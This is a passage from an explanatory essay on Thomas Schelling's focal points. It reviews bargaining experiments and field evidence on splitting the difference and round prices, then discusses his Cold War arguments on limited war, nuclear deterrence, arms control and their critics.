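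The same review reports a test that resembles Schelling's tax puzzle. In 1992 Mehta and colleagues gave two players four cards each and let them bargain over £10, which they could earn only by pooling their four aces. The number of aces each player held did not affect what they could demand. When each held two aces, 95 per cent demanded £5, but when one held three and the other held one, only about half did. A third of those with one ace asked for £2.50, while 12 per cent of those with three asked for £7.50. The division of aces influenced demands, but an equal split remained popular.

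In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) made the task look more like bargaining. Two players saw a grid with their "bases" on opposite sides and discs worth money scattered between them. Each player secretly chose which discs to claim. If both claimed the same disc, neither got anything; otherwise, each kept what they had claimed. In some layouts the discs lay nearer to one base or the other, which suggested that each player should take those on their own side. In others, all the discs were equally far from both bases, so their positions didn't suggest how to divide them.

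Players strongly favoured the discs on their own side, and earned more in these layouts than in the neutral ones. The effect was weaker but persisted when the suggested division was £6 to £5 rather than £5 each. Ownership may explain the difference from the X and Y experiment, because a disc beside a player's base seems to belong to that player, while the label X had no connection with either player.

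Conflict of interest remains the main obstacle to coordination, and hiding the other side's payoffs does little to remove it. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) told players only their own payoffs. This information could not help players coordinate, but they failed to ignore it, and the focal cues had only small effects.

### Levels of reasoning and team reasoning

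Economists have two main explanations of how people find focal points. In the first, levels of reasoning, a player expects the other to be naive and choose on impulse, and picks the best response. A more sophisticated player responds to someone who reasons this way, and so on for a few steps. If naive players lean towards a prominent label, players at higher levels will choose it too.

Crawford and his co-authors favoured this explanation because it fits the way their players failed to coordinate. Suppose each player expects the other to choose his own favourite 55 per cent of the time. When the payoffs are $5.10 and $5, giving way by choosing the other player's favourite is worth 0.55 × $5, or $2.75, on average, while holding out for one's own is worth 0.45 × $5.10, or about $2.30. Both players therefore give way and fail to coordinate. When the payoffs are $10 and $5, holding out is worth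 $4.50 and giving way is still worth $2.75, so both hold out and again fail to coordinate. In the experiment, the players whom X favoured were less likely than the others to choose it when the larger payoff was $5.10, while at $6 and $10 most players on both sides chose their own favourite.

In the second explanation, team reasoning, each player asks "What should we do?" and then plays his part in the best joint plan. This is closer to Schelling's own view, since he rejected the idea that players start from what a naive person would choose.

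The two theories often predict the same choice, but they differ in some games. Suppose two players can match on any of three options, two of which pay each player 10 while the third pays 9. If nothing distinguishes the two better options, a player who responds to a naive opponent will choose one of them and risk failing to match. A team reasoner will see that choosing between them at random is worth only 5 on average, and will take the 9. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2025) reports that experiments of this type suggest most people can reason in either way, and that small details of the game influence which they use. Both theories also face the difficulty that experimenters can't be sure in advance what will stand out to participants (Wolff, 2017).

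The 2025 paper separates the theories more sharply by changing one rule of the bargaining table. If both players claim the same disc, they lose only that disc and keep their other claims. Claiming every disc now never earns a player less than claiming only some. Players who only respond to what the other might do, at any level of reasoning, should therefore claim every disc, and two such players will get nothing. Team reasoners should divide the discs as equally as they can.

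The experimenters tested 100 people on 24 layouts, at the same time as the 2013 experiment. Between 35 and 63 per cent of players claimed everything, depending on the layout. Forty-one people claimed everything in most of their games, but 45 usually claimed only one share of the most equal division available. When position suggested an unequal division, 68 per cent of the disadvantaged players who claimed a single share took the smaller one.

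A dislike of inequality does not easily explain such restraint. If the other player is about to take an £8 disc and leave me one worth £3, I can claim both, keep my £3 and leave him with nothing. Someone who minds being behind more than being ahead should prefer that. But a reluctance to destroy another person's money would also make people leave discs alone, so the experiment does not establish team reasoning beyond doubt. The benefit from the focal point itself was also modest, as players earned 43 per cent of the available money when position suggested a division and 40 per cent when it didn't.

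### Should rational players use labels?

Schelling thought that people do use labels, and that ideally rational players would and should use them too. Harsanyi disagreed and, as Myerson describes it, postulated that rational behaviour in a game should depend only on the payoffs. The case for this is strong, because a label does not change what anyone gets, so two games that differ only in their labels pose the same problem. And if two bargainers are in identical positions, neither has any reason to expect a larger concession than he would make in the other's place. In 1988 Harsanyi and Selten published a rule that selects one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone. Such a rule would give definite predictions without any knowledge of the players' culture.

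Schelling answered with an example in which two players have $100 to divide and readily agree on $80 for A and $20 for B. Each expected this division, each knew that the other expected it, and both were correct. Harsanyi would have to find a mistake in their reasoning, but there is none unless he defines rationality to include equal treatment. Schelling accepted that the players needed a clue to arrive at the same expectation, since there are 9,999 ways to divide $100 to the nearest cent. Equality is one possible clue, but so is a notice on the wall that reads "A $80, B $20". How often players choose an equal split therefore has to be determined by observation rather than proof.

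Schelling extended the argument to Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, which is the outcome that gives the largest product of the two players' gains. He imagined two game theorists who find this point compelling when they bargain. If they were instead partners who would both win the same prize by separately picking the same efficient outcome, he guessed that they would choose Nash's point again, because each knows that the other knows it. The point may therefore appeal to them in bargaining because it is a focal point for mathematicians. Even mathematicians might not agree on it, since the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite had derived a different solution from different principles.

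A theory that ignores labels can also lead to poor outcomes. Myerson imagines two people who can each claim or leave an asset worth 99. If only one claims it, he gets 99 and the other gets nothing; if both do, they fight and each loses 1. Their positions are identical, so a theory based only on payoffs must prescribe the same strategy for both. In the only equilibrium where they behave alike, each claims with a probability of 99 per cent and gets nothing on average. Any shared convention about who owns the asset would avoid the fight and secure the whole 99. Myerson uses the example to show how ideas of justice and property can guide even selfish people.

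Experiments on bargaining with communication also count against a theory based on payoffs alone. In the games that Roth and his colleagues ran from 1979, two people divided 100 lottery points, each worth a 1 per cent chance of winning that person's own cash prize. Nash's solution maximises the product of the two players' expected gains. It gives each player 50 points whatever the prizes, because their sizes only multiply that product by a constant. According to the 2020 review, people often chose this division when each knew only their own prize, but often equalised their expected earnings when both knew both prizes. When the experimenters hid the cash values and stated the prizes in chips, people tended to equalise their expected winnings in chips.

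These results are about ordinary people, so Harsanyi could still say that ideal players would behave differently. But even an ideal player has to predict what a partner will do, and in Schelling's view that prediction depends on facts that are not in the payoff table. Theorists therefore have to learn from experiments that most people follow the label X when each player would get $5, but stop when one of them stands to gain ten cents more.

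## Negotiations, limited wars and Cold War policy

People can talk in most negotiations, but Schelling argued that they still need focal points, because talking alone does not settle a bargain like the house sale, in which many prices would suit both sides. Talks end only when both sides reach a point from which neither expects the other to retreat.

A negotiator who has demanded 60 per cent can drop to 50 and hold firm there, because he can at least ask, "If not here, where?" If he drops to 49, the other side will expect him to keep conceding, because nothing distinguishes 49 from 48 or 47. Similarly, an army that falls back to a river can make a stand there without seeming ready to retreat further.

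Schelling saw signs of focal points in ordinary bargaining. A car salesman whose "rock-bottom" price is $2,507.63 is practically asking the customer to knock off the last $7.63. Haggling often ends when someone offers to split the difference. Within a few years of the Second World War, negotiators in the Middle East had agreed to 50-50 splits in several oil-royalty agreements. The countries paying for UNRRA, a relief agency of the 1940s, considered many formulas and chose a flat 1 per cent of gross national product. The United States had wanted that formula, so American power may explain the choice as well as the formula's simplicity does.

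People may also settle on equal shares because they think them fair. Schelling replied that people divide $100 equally even when they can't talk, so an equal split can coordinate their expectations, and that fairness may get much of its influence this way. His reply makes this plausible but doesn't establish it, because people who simply want to be fair would choose equal shares whether or not they could talk.

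A laboratory test with unequal shares avoids this difficulty. The American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) describes a version of the disc experiments in which players had 90 seconds to negotiate by computer. In many pairs, both players claimed the most valuable disc until one gave way just before time ran out. The discs' positions still influenced players, even though they could communicate and position had no bearing on the rules. In one layout, where the positions favoured the left-hand player, that player earned 10 per cent more on average over 72 matches.

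### Splitting the difference outside the laboratory

In *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (2021), Keniston, Larsen and colleagues studied real offers in seven settings: used cars, injury claims, a Spanish game show, Indian rickshaw rides, houses, import tariffs and eBay. They measured where each new offer fell between the previous two. If a seller asks $200 and the buyer offers $160, an offer of $180 splits the difference. Such offers were unusually common in all seven settings.

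The injury claims involved a large American insurer and people who said that its customers had harmed them. In 74,356 of these negotiations, the average settlement was almost $22,000. Only 4 per cent of offers fell at the midpoint, but the other side was 22 percentage points more likely to accept a midpoint offer than the size of the concession alone would predict. The advantage was 12 points for used cars and about 7 points in the tariff talks of 1950–51. The estimates for rickshaws and houses were too imprecise to establish an effect. In most settings, people accepted a midpoint offer more readily than one slightly better for them. But the researchers did not assign offers at random, so negotiators who proposed the midpoint may have differed in other ways.

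The midpoint between two offers need not be a fair price. Suppose the seller would have taken $120 and the buyer would have paid $190. If the midpoint of their offers is $180, splitting the difference gains the seller $60 and the buyer only $10. Keniston and colleagues suggest that people may still see the midpoint as fair, because they don't know each other's limits and treat the gap between the last two offers as the amount in dispute. If so, the midpoint seems fair partly because the offers have made it stand out. A negotiator can exploit this only up to a point, since people were less likely to split the difference when the first two offers were very far apart.

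House prices separate the two explanations better, because nobody thinks €400,000 is fairer than €398,000. In *Focal points and bargaining in housing markets*, Pope, Pope and Sydnor (2015) found that American sale prices clustered sharply at round numbers, especially multiples of $50,000. Neither convenience nor list prices could easily explain the clustering. In *Round-Number Effects in Real Estate Prices*, Englmaier, Roider and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in 5.38 million German property sales. They estimated that nearly seven times as many homes sold for €400,000 as would have if round numbers had no effect.

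The German results also fit Schelling's view that focal points depend on culture and experience. American prices cluster at multiples of 25,000 but German home prices do not, perhaps because Americans are more used to thinking in quarters. Among people buying a flat to live in, 36 per cent paid a multiple of €5,000, compared with about 25 per cent of those buying one to let, who were probably more experienced. But rounding a price by a few thousand euros settles only the end of a negotiation, so it is weaker evidence for Schelling's claim that a focal point can decide which side gets the better deal.

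### Limits in war

Enemies at war often can't negotiate, or wouldn't believe each other if they did. Schelling thought they could still tacitly agree to limit the fighting if the limit differed in kind, not just in degree, from the alternatives. They would also have to accept whatever limit the situation provided, even if it favoured one side.

Schelling's first example was poison gas, which the main armies in Europe stockpiled during the Second World War but hardly used in combat. They could have settled on a rule that allowed some gas, perhaps only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning. But without talks, both sides would have had to guess the same rule, and "no gas" was the only one that needed no explanation. A failed first attempt might have ruined the chance of any limit.

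For the Korean War, Schelling's possible limits included the surrounding sea, the river along the northern border and the thirty-eighth parallel, which had divided North from South before the war. The peninsula's narrow "waist" was another possible stopping place, since an army could advance or retreat to it without seeming to intend to go further. But neither side stopped at the parallel while it thought it could win. United Nations forces crossed it going north in October 1950, and Chinese forces crossed it going south that winter. The armistice line of 1953 runs close to the parallel but follows the battle front. If the parallel worked as a focal point, it did so mainly after the armies had fought to a standstill.

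Historians offer simpler reasons for restraint. Each side in Europe feared that the other would reply with gas, and in 1942 Churchill publicly warned Germany that Britain would use gas if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. Commanders also doubted that gas would help them much. Japan did use gas in China, where its enemy could not reply in kind. "No gas" was as clear a line there as in Europe, so clarity alone was not enough to prevent its use. Jeffrey Legro argues in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) that armed forces also tend to keep to limits on weapons that don't suit their established way of fighting. He compared gas with submarine warfare and the bombing of cities, where restraint broke down in the same war.

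These explanations are partly compatible, since fear of retaliation explains why both sides wanted a limit and Schelling's argument explains why they settled on that one. The European case alone can't show how much each mattered, because both sides feared retaliation, expected little from gas and had a simple rule available. Choosing examples of limits that held also makes tacit agreement look more reliable than it is. Schelling did not claim to have shown that such agreement was likely. He thought the restraint over gas and in Korea was better evidence that war could be limited than all his theory.

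### The line between nuclear and other weapons

Both sides in Korea also used only non-nuclear weapons. Schelling argued that they would have found it much harder to agree tacitly on the size of atomic weapons or on permitted targets, because no size or target is an obvious place to stop. The same reasoning suggests that using even a small nuclear weapon is dangerous, because it removes the clearest limit that both sides can recognize.

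Schelling returned to the subject in his Nobel lecture in 2005. Econlib's *Thomas Schelling* quotes him calling sixty years without nuclear weapons "exploded in anger" a stunning achievement or, failing that, "stunning good fortune". He gave much of the credit to a taboo that John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, had noticed as early as 1953. Dulles deplored the taboo and wanted to remove it, so he had no reason to exaggerate its strength.

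There are other possible explanations for the restraint in using nuclear weapons. In Korea, American leaders had few suitable targets and a limited stockpile, which they might have needed in Europe. They also worried about their allies and about Soviet intervention. Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), argues from the record of American decisions that such considerations don't fully explain the restraint, and that moral and political revulsion mattered too. Her account differs from Schelling's, since a line can coordinate two enemies even if neither thinks crossing it is wrong. Decades of restraint would strengthen both the revulsion and the expectation of further restraint, so it is hard to distinguish their effects by looking at the long record.

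According to the American Economic Association, the economist Robert Sugden thinks the United States and the Soviet Union may have tacitly agreed to give way in each other's spheres of influence. In his view, this may be why the United States did not intervene when Soviet forces invaded Hungary in 1956, and why the Soviet Union backed down over Cuba in 1962. But each superpower also had the stronger conventional forces close to home, which could explain both outcomes without a tacit agreement.

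### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Tacit limits are little help if each side thinks the other is about to strike first. Schelling imagines an armed householder who comes downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

To find out whether such fears could feed on themselves among rational players, Schelling used the following payoffs, with the first side's payoff first in each cell:

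| Surprise attack | Second side attacks | Second side waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First side attacks** | 0, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| **First side waits** | −0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Schelling assumes that both sides would normally wait, because peace is best for both. He then supposes that a side that has decided to wait may still attack, through error or irrationality, and that both sides know the odds. If the chance of this is 20 per cent for each side, waiting is worth 0.64 to each when the other also decides to wait, and attacking is worth only 0.4, so both wait. Once the chance passes 50 per cent, both attack. At 80 per cent, for example, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1.

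Schelling had set out to explain a spiral of fear, but in his model the danger either leaves both sides' decisions unchanged or makes attack certain. He found something closer to a spiral when he gave each side an alarm that might go off by mistake. A more sensitive alarm protects its owner from surprise but makes the owner more likely to attack in error. Each side has a reason to make its alarm more sensitive, and when both do, both are in greater danger.

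A country can therefore gain by making its enemy feel safe. Schelling compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, since neither will do business unless the vault has both padlocks.

Applied to nuclear weapons, the argument makes the aim of arms control to ensure that each side could still retaliate after the other had struck first. If both can, neither gains much by striking first, and neither has to react at once to a doubtful warning. Schelling therefore put protecting weapons ahead of protecting people. He found a defence with an even chance of saving Chicago discouraging, but thought one that saved a large share of the bombers and missiles might be enough to deter an attack. He also thought missile submarines might reassure both sides if neither could find them, so the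 American navy perhaps ought to hope that there was no way to detect them, even though it had to look for one.

Fewer weapons could even make war more likely. Suppose a country needs to have 100 missiles left after an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the country starts with 200 missiles, the attacker needs just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. The larger the force on each side, the harder it is for either to gain a decisive advantage by cheating.

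Schelling warned that this example was too simple to be a strong argument for an arms race, and its conclusion depended heavily on assumptions that later technology changed. From 1970 the United States deployed missiles that each carried three separately aimed warheads. Eight hundred such missiles would carry 2,400 warheads, so a country that struck first could reduce an enemy's equal force of 800 missiles to about 100. Weapons still needed to be able to survive an attack, but the argument for having large numbers of missiles no longer held.

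### Arms control and the bombing of North Vietnam

Several people close to American defence policy took Schelling's ideas seriously. Alain Enthoven, who worked at RAND and then in the Pentagon, told Zeckhauser that Schelling contributed many insights about what makes threats credible. Enthoven also associated him with the idea that distinctions in kind matter, such as the one between nuclear and non-nuclear weapons. Zeckhauser quotes a 1984 judgement that the book's analysis of deterrence was the academic foundation of strategic studies. Schelling also advised Stanley Kubrick on *Dr. Strangelove*, the 1964 film about an accidental nuclear war.

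Schelling's part in arms control is harder to isolate. He published a book on the subject with Morton Halperin in 1961, and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences fits his argument that each side should remain able to retaliate. But that fit is weak evidence that his argument led to the treaty, and he was not the only one making it. Schelling himself cited Bernard Brodie and Albert Wohlstetter, two other strategists who had worked at RAND, on deterrence and the need to protect retaliatory forces.

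The same is true of the Moscow–Washington hotline, which the two governments agreed to set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Schelling had urged governments to prepare ways of communicating during a war, and to decide in advance who would send messages, by what means and on whose authority. He feared that twelve hours of confusion over how to make contact could ruin the chance of keeping a nuclear war limited. Others, including Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, also called for a direct link, and the crisis had shown how slow the existing channels were.

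Schelling's connection with the bombing of North Vietnam is more controversial. According to Econlib, he advised his friend John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, on how to escalate air strikes to intimidate the North's government. Operation Rolling Thunder began in March 1965, lasted more than three years and failed to break the government's will. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), portrays Schelling as more doubtful. In his account, the two men could not think of a demand that the North would obey in a way that the Americans could soon verify and the North could not reverse once the bombing stopped. Schelling thought that the bombing would work within about three weeks or not at all.

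These accounts agree that Schelling helped an official think about coercive bombing, but not that the campaign followed his advice. In one respect, the campaign went against *The Strategy of Conflict*. The book recommends limits that differ in kind, and gives the example of earlier American aid to the French in Indochina, which included equipment but not troops. Rolling Thunder increased the pressure by degrees, so it gave the North no obvious place to settle. Still, a theory of bargaining through violence could encourage officials to think they could control an enemy's response, even if its author was more cautious. In 1970, according to Daniel Ellsberg, a former student, Schelling and other Harvard scholars visited Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, and resigned as advisers over American military action in Cambodia.

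### Moral and political objections

The political scientist Philip Green argued in *Deadly Logic* (1966) that deterrence theorists relied on an unrealistic picture of rational governments and presented political judgements as if they were science. Schelling had anticipated part of this criticism. He described even an orderly government as an imperfect decision system, whose choice in a crisis may depend on who is in the room, which studies are ready and who argues most forcefully. He thought no government has a firm plan for every important contingency. But his model of surprise attack treats each state as a single player and reduces all these failings to one probability that both sides know. In a real crisis, neither side knows that probability, and quarrels inside a government may change it from hour to hour.

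In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964), Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician and game theorist whose earlier work Schelling had praised, objected that strategic thinking pushed questions of conscience aside. Parts of *The Strategy of Conflict* give good grounds for this objection. Schelling compares nuclear deterrence to the ancient practice of exchanging hostages, with whole populations as the hostages. He accepts that, by the same logic, weapons that kill more civilians might make deterrence safer. He defends this reasoning on the grounds that the weapons already exist, and that in a lawless world hostages may be the only way for distrustful enemies to keep a bargain.

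This is a moral argument, since it justifies threatening civilians on the grounds that the threat prevents war. It depends on how likely deterrence is to fail and whether a safer arrangement is possible, neither of which can be determined from the models. Zeckhauser defends Schelling's approach on more practical grounds, saying that looking at a conflict from the other side's position improves understanding and is as useful to hard-hearted people as to soft-hearted ones. That answers the charge that strategists ignore their enemies' point of view, but not Rapoport's objection to what they are prepared to threaten.

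In *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), the historians Paul Erickson, Judy Klein, Lorraine Daston and colleagues place such work in a wider Cold War effort to replace personal judgement with formal rules of rational choice that anyone, or even a machine, could apply. Schelling only partly fits this account. He used payoff tables with invented numbers, which can make a guess look like a measurement. But he insisted that nobody can deduce what two players will understand by a hint, any more than one can prove that a joke is funny.

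Abbey (1991), in *Reading Between the Matrices*, argues that this second side of Schelling undermines the first. If agreement depends on context, imagination and how well people know each other, game theory can't explain it by formal deduction. She quotes a 1961 review by Martin Shubik, who thought the book would have been much stronger without most of its references to game theory. Abbey is right that the two sides conflict if the theory has to predict which outcome people will choose, but they are compatible if it only has to show why people need a shared expectation, which researchers then identify by observation. Cold War planners could seldom observe such expectations in advance, because they had no earlier nuclear wars to study.
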